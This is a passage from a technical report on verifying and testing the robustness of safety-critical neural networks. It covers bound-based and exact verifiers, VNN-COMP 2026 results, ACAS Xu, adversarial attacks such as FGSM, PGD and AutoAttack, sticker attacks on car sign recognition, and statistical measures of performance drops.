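The right-hand side is lowest at x1 = 0.38 and x2 = 0.18, where it equals 0.34, so the property holds. At ε = 0.14 the same calculation gives only 0.28, although the true minimum is 0.32. The property still holds, but linear bounds fail to prove it. For this network, they can prove it up to an ε of about 0.133.

Linear bounds are sound but incomplete, like interval bounds. Most leading verifiers rely on them or on related shapes such as zonotopes, which also preserve some of the dependence between neurons. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reproduce the developers' descriptions of 13 tools. One of them, α,β-CROWN, calculates linear bounds on a graphics card and adjusts the slopes of the lines to make the bounds as tight as it can.

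### Exact solvers

An exact solver avoids this loss by treating the two sides of each bend as separate cases. For example, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver searches for values that satisfy the input limits, the network's equations and the opposite of the property, which here is y ≤ 0.3. Any such values are a counterexample, and if none exist, the property is proved.

Without the max functions this would be easy, because the other conditions are linear and standard algorithms solve linear systems quickly. Each ReLU adds a choice: either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z < 0 and h = 0. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that these choices quickly cause exponential growth in the number of possibilities the solver has to explore.

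Mixed-integer programming expresses the same choice with a variable a that can only be 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and a = 0 forces h = 0. For the small network at ε = 0.2, only h2 needs such a variable, since x1 + x2 is always positive. The solver minimises y subject to these conditions and finds a minimum of 0.2, below the threshold.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a solver of the same name that postpones many of the choices between a neuron's two cases. The solver starts with values that may contradict some of the ReLUs and repairs these contradictions one at a time. It splits a neuron into two cases only after five repairs to that neuron, and often doesn't need to split it at all.

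Both types of exact solver are sound and complete if their arithmetic is exact. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic because exact fractions are at least ten times slower, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their checks on the rounding error did not guarantee soundness.

### Branch and bound

The best current verifiers combine fast bounds with case splitting. They calculate bounds for the whole box and stop if these prove or disprove robustness. Otherwise they split the problem in two, usually at a neuron whose sign is uncertain, and calculate tighter bounds for each half.

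At ε = 0.14, where linear bounds failed, the small network needs one split:

- If x1 ≥ x2, then y = 2·x2, which is at least 0.32.
- If x1 < x2, then h2 = 0 and y = x1 + x2, which is at least 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52.

Both are above 0.3, so this is a proof. At ε = 0.2, the first case of the same split includes the readings (0.5, 0.1), which made the network miss the obstacle in the previous section, so the verifier reports them as a counterexample with y = 0.2. The second case remains safe, with y at least 0.4.

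These cases also give the exact limit. The lowest y in the square is 2·(0.3 − ε), which reaches 0.3 at ε = 0.15. The network therefore reports the obstacle for any drift smaller than 0.15.

In a larger network each half may need splitting again, which produces a tree of cases. Fixing one neuron's sign narrows the ranges of later neurons and often fixes their signs too. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10 per cent of the neurons often settled all the others. Verifiers can also split the ranges of the inputs, which works well when the network has only a few inputs.

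| Method | Proves the small network for ε below | Sound? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 0.075 | Yes | No |
| Linear bounds | 0.133 | Yes | No |
| SMT or mixed-integer solver | 0.15 | Yes, with exact arithmetic | Yes |
| Branch and bound | 0.15 | Yes, with exact arithmetic | Yes, for ReLU networks |

### Why exact verification is NP-hard

A network with 300 ReLUs can have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. A cleverer method might avoid most of them, but probably not for every network, because a verifier that was always fast could also solve 3-SAT, a logic problem for which nobody has found a fast general method.

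A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. A network can represent the formula by using 1 for true and 0 for false. The example clause fails only when A and B are 0 and C is 1. The neuron max(0, C − A − B) outputs 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. With one such neuron per clause, the network can compute y1 = 1 − (number of failed clauses). The formula is satisfiable if some choice of zeros and ones makes y1 equal to 1.

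The inputs could take fractional values such as 0.5. To exclude these values, the network has a second output, y2, which is the sum of max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1) over all variables x. Each term is zero at 0 and at 1 and positive in between, so requiring y2 ≤ 0 forces every x to be 0 or 1. A verifier that decides whether any inputs between 0 and 1 give y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0 therefore also decides whether the formula can be satisfied. The network needs only one hidden layer, with one neuron per clause and two per variable.

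Problems at least as hard as 3-SAT in this sense are called NP-hard. The result concerns the worst case, and ordinary cases can be much easier. The 2026 competition included 100 networks made from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and four verifiers settled all of them within time limits that averaged about 100 seconds.

### ACAS Xu from 2017 to 2026

Exact verification had its first well-known success with the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks. Katz and colleagues worked with a version made of 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs, that recommends the action with the lowest score. They first tested five general-purpose solvers on eight simple properties, with a limit of four hours per property. The best of these solvers settled three. Their own solver, Reluplex, settled all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

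They then checked ten more realistic requirements. One was that if the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" must stay below a fixed value. Reluplex proved this for 41 of the 45 networks, taking an average of 2.7 hours each, and timed out on the other four. It also proved that 42 networks would never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with an intruder directly ahead.

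Another requirement was that "clear of conflict" must never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is far away and slow. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks. The engineers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advice. Attempting a proof is a good way to discover that a requirement is too strict, as this one was.

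The 2026 competition used the same ten requirements, which make 186 combinations of network and property. Three verifiers settled every combination within the 116-second limit, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47. Many took about two seconds. Graphics cards account for part of the improvement, but nnenum ran on ordinary processors and settled 183 combinations, with one error, so better algorithms must account for much of it.

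### What the 2026 competition could settle

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which the organisers run each team's verifier on rented computers of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Eleven teams took part in 2026, up from eight in the edition described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The main track had 3,373 instances on 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 instances (94 per cent), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

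Nearly a third of the instances came from small networks that classify sentences. Without them the winner's share was 91 per cent. Its results varied widely between types of network:

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
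| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is the largest network in the table, but some of its properties are easier to verify because they allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most neurons with a fixed sign. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but much harder to verify, because they contain operations for which linear bounds are loose.

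No tool proved any property of the traffic sign networks, which store most of their weights as +1 or −1 to save memory. This is the most worrying result for anyone building a car, although the test used only three images per network and included fairly large perturbations.

The shares in the table measure how well the verifiers perform, not how robust the networks are. The people who proposed the CIFAR-100 and transformer instances had removed images that a simple method could already verify. Ladner and colleagues report a separate experiment that gives figures for the networks themselves, using image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. One classifier labelled 83.5 per cent of 10,000 small CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. With ε = 2/255, which lets each colour value change by up to two of its 255 steps, α,β-CROWN proved the classifier both correct and robust on 66.0 per cent of the photographs.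 It ran out of time on 6.6 per cent, even with 1,000 seconds for each image.

Training the same design to withstand ε = 8/255 reduced its ordinary accuracy to 57.2 per cent and its proved accuracy to 35.5 per cent. A product team would probably not accept that loss for a proof. The proved figure is a lower limit on the network's accuracy under perturbations of this size, and its measured accuracy under attack is an upper limit.

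### Can engineers trust the verifier?

A verifier is a complicated program and can have bugs. VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. In the main track, α,β-CROWN had one incorrect result, nnenum had 58, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate, a newcomer, had 955 incorrect results, which its developer blames on a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples.

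False proofs are harder to detect than false counterexamples, which anyone can expose by running the network on them. If two tools disagree, the organisers accept the reported counterexample only if it works, so a false proof goes undetected until somebody finds an input that refutes it.

On the competition's vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while the winner reported 123. No other tool found a counterexample for any instance ACT reported as proved. But the proposers had already removed most of the images with findable counterexamples, and a tool that always answered "proved" would have got the same perfect score. The competition therefore could not show whether ACT's result was genuine.

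Some entries do not attempt sound proofs in every case. SobolBox samples many inputs and may report that a property holds if neither the samples nor a further search reveals a violation. Its developer describes such answers as high-confidence but unsound, and two of its answers on one image benchmark were incorrect. Statistical techniques such as randomised smoothing can handle larger networks, but their guarantees hold only with a stated probability.

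As the two main remedies, researchers build test problems with known answers, like the 3-SAT networks, and are developing verifiers that write out each proof so that a simpler program can check it. The competition's organisers want to require such proofs eventually. The requirement would be especially useful for tools like Vibecheck, which came second in 2026 with no incorrect results in the main track. Its two developers created it in two months with an AI coding assistant, so a customer might reasonably prefer checking its proofs to relying on its code.

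A correct proof also applies to the network as a mathematical function, and the chip in the machine may round its numbers differently.

### The bearing study

EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace applied formal methods to an industrial neural network in a study published in April 2023, Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA). The network estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing in an aircraft, and maintenance staff on the ground use the estimate. According to the summary in EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, formal methods provided concrete evidence about the network's stability and robustness, and about whether it behaved as intended. The agency also concluded that the tools needed to scale better.

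Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, give more detail on how Collins verified an estimator of this kind. They wrote requirements as mathematical properties, including stability and monotonicity, which requires the estimate to move in the right direction as the readings show steadily more wear. They wanted these properties to hold throughout the domain but proved them only around the points of a test dataset. They did not establish how well those points represent the rest of the domain, and left that for later work.

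For a network with few inputs, an engineer can close this gap by dividing the entire domain into boxes and verifying each one. Clavière presents such an approach from Collins in *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*. With five inputs, ten slices per input make 100,000 boxes, which a fast verifier can handle. The bearing networks that Collins submitted to VNN-COMP have 400 to 800 inputs, so ten slices per input would make at least 10⁴⁰⁰ boxes.

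Proving robustness around individual input points has become much easier since 2023. Collins's three competition networks have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters, and the properties being checked allow some input readings to vary by up to 40 per cent. In 2026, seven verifiers settled all 62 instances, proving 45 and finding counterexamples to 17. The scaling problem that EASA described therefore no longer applies to networks of this size, although it still applies to many camera networks. The agency carried the ForMuLA results into a later project that includes drone collision avoidance and visual inspection for maintenance.

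### Networks in a loop

The ACAS Xu proofs concern one piece of advice at one moment. To establish reachability, a verifier has to follow the aircraft through a whole series of advice, which it does with sets of states:

1. Start with every state the machine might begin in, such as a range of distances and speeds.
2. Bound the network's output over that set.
3. Use the equations of motion to calculate every state the machine could reach before the network next runs.
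4. Check that none of these states is forbidden, then repeat from step 2 with the new set.

Errors accumulate because each step slightly overestimates the set of states the machine could reach. If every step made the set 5 per cent too wide, then after 50 steps it would be more than 11 times too wide, and the analysis would report an impossible crash as possible. Verifiers reduce this error by splitting the starting set and by keeping formulas that link the machine's state to the network's output.

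*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools tackled 12 problems of this kind. In one, a small network controls the speed of a car travelling at about 30 metres per second. The car ahead starts 79 to 100 metres away and suddenly brakes. The tool must prove that the gap stays above a safe distance for five seconds. The network runs every tenth of a second, so the analysis covers 50 steps.

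A collision avoidance problem is harder because the sets branch. It uses nine networks, one for each possible piece of previous advice, so the current output determines which network runs next. After "clear of conflict", the pilot may also choose among three accelerations, so three seconds of that advice allow 27 sequences of accelerations.

One of the four tools, immrax, treats the controller as running continuously rather than at fixed intervals, so its results apply to a slightly different car. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian (2019) proved that networks inspired by ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu, were safe if the aircraft's movements stayed within certain bounds. Relaxing the bounds led to potentially unsafe encounters. If a pilot reacts more slowly than assumed in the model, the proof no longer applies.

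Another approach avoids following the machine step by step. The engineer defines a set of safe states and proves that every state in the set leads to another state in the set, so the machine can never leave it, however long it runs. VNN-COMP 2026 included 12 such problems with two to six state variables, and three verifiers settled all of them. Two verifiers also settled all 80 instances of a related problem about the stability of a quadrotor drone, 68 of them with proofs. In that problem, a small network replaced the drone's equations of motion, so the proofs apply to the real drone only as far as the network reproduces the drone's motion.

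### Is a pixel-wise ε the right perturbation?

The main objection to robustness proofs for neural networks that process camera images is that the pixel changes they assume differ from those that occur on roads and runways. A proof with ε = 2/255 covers every combination of independent pixel changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range, including many that no weather could produce. It does not cover fog, which can change most of the pixels by much more.

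The small network has the same problem. Suppose dirt on a shared cover dims both sensors by the same factor g, so the readings are 0.5·g and 0.3·g. Then y = 0.6·g, and the network reports the obstacle for any g above 0.5. Dimming by 40 per cent is therefore harmless, although it moves x1 by 0.2. The smallest square that includes this change has ε = 0.2 and also contains the counterexample (0.5, 0.1). An engineer who looked only at ε would wrongly conclude that this dimming could make the network miss the obstacle.

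An engineer can describe a real perturbation mathematically and use that description to compute the network's input, so that the verifier works with the strength of the perturbation instead of individual pixels. This is easy for a uniform change in brightness, which adds the same number to every pixel. The engineer can approximate blur by mixing the sharp image with a blurred copy, again using one number for the strength. Rotation is harder because it moves the image across the pixel grid, and pixel values change nonlinearly with the angle.

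The MetaRoom benchmark in VNN-COMP tests robustness to camera movement, using detailed three-dimensional scans of rooms. It sets a range for each pixel based on how that pixel varies as the camera moves, and the verifiers checked all images within those ranges. The best tools settled 99 of 100 instances, 93 of them by proving robustness. However, the movements were tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. The 5-degree rotation in ISO/IEC's example is 20,000 times larger, though it turns the photograph rather than the camera. Because the ranges treat each pixel separately, a counterexample may also be an image that no camera position would produce.

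Other researchers train a second network to generate realistic changes and verify the two networks together. In one benchmark, the generator slants handwritten digits, and six verifiers settled all 72 instances, 64 of them with proofs. In another, an aircraft steers along a taxiway by camera. The generator turns the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers describing the surroundings into an image, which the controller uses to steer, so the verifier handles only four inputs. Nine verifiers settled all 60 instances, 59 of them with proofs.

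The taxiway proofs come closest to answering the objection, because they cover ranges of positions and headings that a pilot would recognise. They depend on the image generator just as closed-loop proofs depend on the equations of motion. If the generator cannot produce a wet taxiway at sunset, the proof does not cover that case, and nobody has a formal method for showing that a generator can produce every image a camera might capture.

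The objection therefore holds for most published proofs about images, including those with the highest scores in the competition. It is much weaker for ACAS Xu or the bearing estimator, where ε can be a distance in metres or a known sensor error.

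## Adversarial testing: searching for the worst input

No tool in the 2026 verification competition could prove anything about the traffic sign networks, but the winner found counterexamples for most instances. Finding one bad input is usually much easier than ruling out all of them. Adversarial testing searches for bad inputs without attempting a proof, so engineers can use it on networks that are far too large to verify.

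### Following the gradient

A loss function L(x, c) measures how wrong the network's output is for an input x whose correct answer is c. During training, developers keep the inputs fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss. An attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise it:

maximise L(x′, c) subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The permitted inputs form the same box as in the definition of local robustness. If the loss rises so far that the network's answer changes, the tester has found an adversarial input.

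Most attacks use the gradient ∇L, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each input value increases. Computing it takes one pass forwards through the network and one backwards. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) then moves every input value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, c))

The sign is +1 for a positive slope, −1 for a negative one and 0 for a flat one.

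For the small network, a lower y is worse, so the engineer can use L = −y. Near (0.5, 0.3), y equals 2·x2, so the gradient of L is (0, −2) and its sign is (0, −1). With ε = 0.16, one step leaves x1 at 0.5 and moves x2 to 0.14. The output y falls to 0.28 and the network misses the obstacle. Following the gradient produces a miss in one step, even though the inputs that cause one fill only about 3 per cent of the square.

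FGSM assumes that the slope stays the same all the way across the box. That is true here, but in a deep network the slope can change many times. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), c)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any value outside the box back to the box's edge. With α = 0.06, x2 goes from 0.3 to 0.24, then 0.18, then 0.12, which Π raises to 0.14.

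Testers often repeat PGD from several random starting points in case one search gets stuck. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tried 100,000 starting points per image on a handful of images and found that the searches ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but conceded that isolated, worse inputs might exist.

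### Why a failed search proves nothing

A successful attack is conclusive, because anyone can run the network on (0.5, 0.14) and get 0.28, but a failed attack does not prove that the network is safe. At ε = 0.14, the FGSM step reaches x2 = 0.16 and y = 0.32, so it finds no failure. The network is in fact safe for any ε below 0.15, but only the proof shows that.

Now suppose the engineer adds a preprocessing step that rounds each reading to two decimal places. Tiny changes in a reading usually don't change its rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and FGSM leaves the input unchanged. It finds no failure at ε = 0.16 either, although the network still misses the obstacle at x2 = 0.14. The engineer could not tell this case from the safe one by the attack's result alone.

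Researchers call this effect gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes ways around it. For a rounding step, the tester runs the network with rounding in place but calculates the gradient as if rounding changed nothing. In the example, this leads directly to x2 = 0.14. For a defence that alters its input at random, the tester averages the gradient over many random draws. Embedded software routinely rounds numbers, so masking can occur even in a product with no deliberate defence.

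### How published defences fell

Athalye and his co-authors examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted in 2018. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the team's new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

Researchers then began to test their defences against adaptive attacks, each designed for one particular defence. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with such a test, but in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all 13 defences that they examined. The original tests had often reused an attack designed for an earlier defence. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used only well-known techniques, so the problem was how researchers tested rather than a lack of tools. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

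Checklists look for warning signs of gradient masking, such as random guesses finding failures that the gradient attack missed, or the attack doing no better when ε grows. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that these signs do not cover every case, so a defence can pass the checklist even when its apparent robustness comes from masking.

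Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, automated as much of the testing as they could. Their tool, AutoAttack, runs four attacks without any manual tuning:

- Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve them when progress stalls. They use different loss functions, because the usual one goes flat when a network is very confident.
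- A third looks for the smallest change that flips the answer.
- The fourth, Square Attack, ignores gradients and searches at random.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. The variety matters because one attack can succeed where another fails. One defence kept 79.7 per cent accuracy under PGD with the usual loss, but only 41.2 per cent under PGD with the other loss. Another defence, k-winners-take-all, is designed to make gradients useless. The third attack failed against it on every image, but Square Attack reduced its accuracy from 79.3 to 20.4 per cent.

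Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers. It found a lower accuracy than the papers had reported for 48 of the networks, and lower by more than 10 percentage points for 13. The table shows five of these networks, tested on the small CIFAR-10 photographs with an ε of about 8/255. The last column comes from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that also records the results of stronger attacks.

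| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under attack, as first reported | Under AutoAttack | Under best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with extra data | 89.7% | 62.5% | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| Adversarial training | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.0% | 44.0% |
| Feature scattering | 90.0% | 60.6% | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3% | 52.4% | 18.5% | 7.4% |
| Restricted hidden space | 89.2% | 32.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

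Adversarial training, the method of Mądry and colleagues, runs an attack during training and teaches the network the correct answers for the inputs the attack finds. The fairly plain versions of this method in the first two rows lost only three points each. Going by the papers' own figures, a buyer would have preferred k-winners-take-all to plain adversarial training.

### The best defended networks

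In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench was a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). It correctly classifies 93.7 per cent of unaltered images and 73.7 per cent of images under attack with ε = 8/255. An ordinary network on the same list scores 94.8 per cent and 0 per cent. Adversarial training has improved a great deal since 2017, but the best network on the list still misclassifies more than a quarter of images under attack.

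Some of those failures may be due to labels that no longer fit the altered images. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the images that had fooled their network, and found that some no longer matched their original labels. From this small study they estimate that human accuracy would level off near 90 per cent. They predict that the accuracy of ever larger networks would level off at about the same point.

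The second entry shows why AutoAttack alone is not enough. It is the top network with an added component called MeanSparse, which raises the AutoAttack score from 73.7 to 75.3 per cent. An attack adapted to MeanSparse then lowered the score to 73.1 per cent, slightly below the original network's score. On RobustBench's list for CIFAR-100, a similar task with 100 categories, an adapted attack also lowered the score with MeanSparse from 44.8 to 42.3 per cent, compared with 42.7 per cent for the network without it.

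*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a higher figure than any of these: 76.6 per cent on CIFAR-10. The network behaves partly at random, and it was tested with a version of AutoAttack that averages over the randomness. This figure too is only an upper limit on the network's robustness, and randomised defences have often proved weaker than reported. Croce and Hein tested nine randomised settings from earlier papers and lowered the reported accuracy by more than 10 points in seven.

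Attacks and proofs occasionally give almost the same estimate of a network's robustness. A proof shows that one small network on the leaderboard is correct and robust on 32.24 per cent of the images, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64 per cent. Its true robust accuracy must lie between these figures, which are only 0.4 percentage points apart. However, the network classifies only 44.7 per cent of unaltered images correctly.

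### Is the draft standard's test strong enough?

The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 covers the measurement of adversarial robustness in two sentences. The tester can fix a maximum perturbation and count how many altered inputs the network misclassifies. The draft lists FGSM, PGD, an interpretability technique and "etc" as ways to alter the inputs. It therefore allows stronger attacks but does not require them, and it does not mention combinations of attacks or adaptive attacks.

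This is a serious weakness, because the measured failure rate is only a minimum. A network passes if that rate is below the developer's threshold, so a weaker attack makes a pass more likely. If the threshold for k-winners-take-all had been 50 per cent, the network would have passed when tested with the original paper's attack, which made it fail on 47.6 per cent of images. The best known attack makes it fail on 92.6 per cent.

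Requiring a combination such as AutoAttack would be an easy improvement. According to Croce and Hein, it takes about as much computation as the weaker tests researchers were already using. Adaptive attacks are harder to write into a standard. RobustBench describes them as very time-consuming and, by definition, impossible to standardise. But a standard could require that someone independent of the developer spend a stated amount of effort trying to break the network, without prescribing how. Companies already buy security tests of their computer systems on similar terms. The test report should then give the result as "at least 12 per cent of inputs fail" rather than "12 per cent fail".

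### Stickers on real traffic signs

The attacks described so far use the network's weights and can change every pixel. An attacker targeting a passing car would normally have neither advantage. They would have to develop the attack on a different network, called a surrogate, and hope that it also worked on the car's. The altered object would also have to cause errors as its distance and angle from the camera changed.

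*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. Such reports usually covered a single vehicle model. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the first larger test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2025. They tested four recent car models from popular US brands against three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from the car. They reproduced each attack using two surrogates and tried it on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs.

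Not every car recognises both signs, which left 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign. The team ran each combination three times. The car recognised the sign every time in 28 combinations and missed it every time in the other two, so the attacks had an overall success rate of 6.7 per cent. In the original papers, those attacks had an average success rate of 51.6 per cent against unfamiliar research networks.

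Both successful attacks involved stop signs and the same car model, and the researchers informed its manufacturer. The original papers had reported success rates of only 18.9 and 46.1 per cent for these two attacks. The third attack had the highest published rate, 89.8 per cent, but worked on none of the cars. Results on research networks were therefore poor predictors of which attacks would work on commercial cars.

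One likely reason for the low success rate is that many cars store a sign in memory once they detect it. The researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four car models still registered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work whenever the car could detect it. If the attack works 90 per cent of the time and the car has ten independent chances to detect the sign, the sign stays hidden on only 35 per cent of approaches.

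Memory makes an attack more likely to succeed when the aim is to make the car detect a sign that isn't there, because one false detection is enough. An attack that works 10 per cent of the time would succeed on 65 per cent of approaches. These figures are only illustrative, because successive camera images are not really independent. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rates of published hiding attacks to allow for memory, some fell from between 50 and 90 per cent to 6.6 per cent or less, even though the attacker had full access to the network.

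But memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the attacks failed on the fourth car, which showed no such memory, and the only car on which they succeeded has it. The cars' networks probably also differ from the surrogates in ways that affect whether the attacks work, but outsiders cannot check because carmakers keep the networks secret.

The study is only partly reassuring. Three failures in a row are weak evidence that an attack does not work, because an attack that worked one time in five would still fail three times in a row about half the time. All the drives took place in bright sunshine at 5 miles an hour, and the team did not test the cars with fake signs, although its analysis suggests that those attacks are easier. The team estimates that the results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023, but that figure counts every car sold by five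 brands, one of which was not in the test.

### Do worst-case inputs matter if nobody is attacking?

Many safety engineers doubt that worst-case inputs are relevant, because the disturbances they worry about, such as rain, dirt and worn sensors, aren't chosen to do the most harm. Simple arithmetic supports this doubt. In a network that only adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight of size w, changing every input by ε in the most harmful direction shifts the sum by n·w·ε. Changes of the same size in random directions typically shift it by only about √n·w·ε, because most of them cancel out.

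With two inputs, the worst case differs little from the typical one. But the landing system's camera image has 786,432 values, so the worst case is nearly 900 times as large as the typical one. TR 5469 (Bureau of Indian Standards edition) states that the types of model that are vulnerable to adversarial attacks are generally robust against noise. Real networks are not as simple as this example, but similar cancellation helps explain that pattern.

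Defending a network against attack can also make it less accurate when there is no attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 30 defended networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with ordinary networks of the same design. The defended networks were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered photographs. If nobody ever attacks the machine, the defence makes it less safe and brings no benefit. TR 5469 describes the properties that protect against adversarial attacks as "contradictory" to those that ensure functional safety.

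However, TR 5469 warns that hardware failures or input noise could also shift a network's output noticeably. The cancellation argument assumes that the input values change independently, but dirt on a lens or a drifting sensor pushes many of them the same way at once. Rare inputs also turn up eventually. If each car in a fleet of 10,000 has a camera that takes 30 images a second, the fleet produces about 1.08 billion images an hour and would encounter a one-in-a-billion image about once an hour. The draft of 24029-3 treats adversarial robustness as part of "in-domain" robustness, which covers conditions that can arise in the intended use.

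TR 5469 recommends working out how an attack would affect safety before deciding on countermeasures. The likelihood of an attack depends on the camera and the preprocessing as well as on the network. It may be reasonable to omit protection if the only people who could attack the system are the ones an attack would hurt. That could apply to a machine in a locked workshop, but not to a car, since anyone can put a sticker on a stop sign.

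The case against worst-case testing is convincing when the test changes pixels independently and no attacker can reach the machine. It is much weaker for the small network, where an engineer needs to know that one sensor drifting low by 0.16 hides an obstacle, whether or not the drift is deliberate. For a camera network, the search can cover brightness, blur or camera angle, as some proofs do. It would then identify the most harmful conditions it could find within realistic limits, but it would not show how often the machine will meet them.

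## Statistical assessment: performance drops and failure probabilities

Attacking the small network showed that it misses an obstacle when one reading drifts low by 0.16, but not how often this would happen. Statistical methods estimate how often a network fails by running it on a sample of inputs and counting its mistakes. Some measure a performance drop, which is the difference between the network's accuracy with and without a perturbation. Others estimate a failure probability, which is the chance that an input from a stated distribution makes the network fail.

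### Choosing the perturbations

A performance drop is useful only if the perturbation resembles something that can happen to the machine. *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, by Awadid and Robert, describes a tool from Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy AI for industry. The tool adds noise to represent electrical interference, blurs images to represent a vibrating camera, and deletes pixels, lines or columns to represent a failing sensor.

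The perturbation must also leave the correct answer unchanged. A stop sign is still recognisable in light fog, but nobody could read it in thick enough fog, so a mistake there is not evidence of a weak network. Automatic measures of image quality only partly solve this problem. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) shows altered images with equal quality scores, only some of which a person can identify.

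In the Confiance.ai procedure, the requirement limits how far the network's behaviour may deviate at a given strength of perturbation. The engineer perturbs the test set, runs the network and compares the results with those for the original images. If the deviation is slightly too large, the engineer can weaken the perturbation until the network passes. This is a good way to find out how much blur a network tolerates, provided the engineer reports the weaker blur as the result. Awadid and Robert mention industrial trials, including one on weld inspection, but the results are confidential.

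### Comparing like with like

The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 describes two ways to arrange the data for such a comparison. A paired data set contains each scene twice, with and without the perturbation, and ideally nothing else differs. The alternative is two separate sets, such as photographs from clear days and foggy days. Separate sets make it easier to use real fog, whereas engineers often create pairs by adding artificial fog. But the foggy photographs may also show different roads or seasons, which could account for part of the drop in performance.

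Testing on paired images also gives a more precise estimate of the performance drop. Suppose a network labels 950 of 1,000 clear images correctly, and 930 of the same images with fog, a drop of 2 percentage points. If fog made 30 correct labels wrong and 10 wrong labels correct, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 3.2 points. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true drop in about 95 of 100 such experiments. With two unrelated sets of 1,000 images and the same scores, the interval runs from −0.1 to 4.1 points, so the engineer could not be sure that fog reduced accuracy.

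If the developer had set a threshold of 3 points, this network would pass under the draft because its measured drop is 2 points, even though the true drop could be above 3. The draft does not specify a confidence level or a minimum number of tests. A safer rule would compare the threshold with the upper end of the confidence interval.

A network can have a small, precisely measured drop in accuracy and still make many mistakes. One whose accuracy falls from 70 to 69 per cent in fog has a smaller drop than one whose accuracy falls from 99 to 97 per cent, but it makes about ten times as many mistakes in fog. The developer therefore needs a threshold for accuracy under the perturbation as well as one for the drop.

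### Corruption benchmarks

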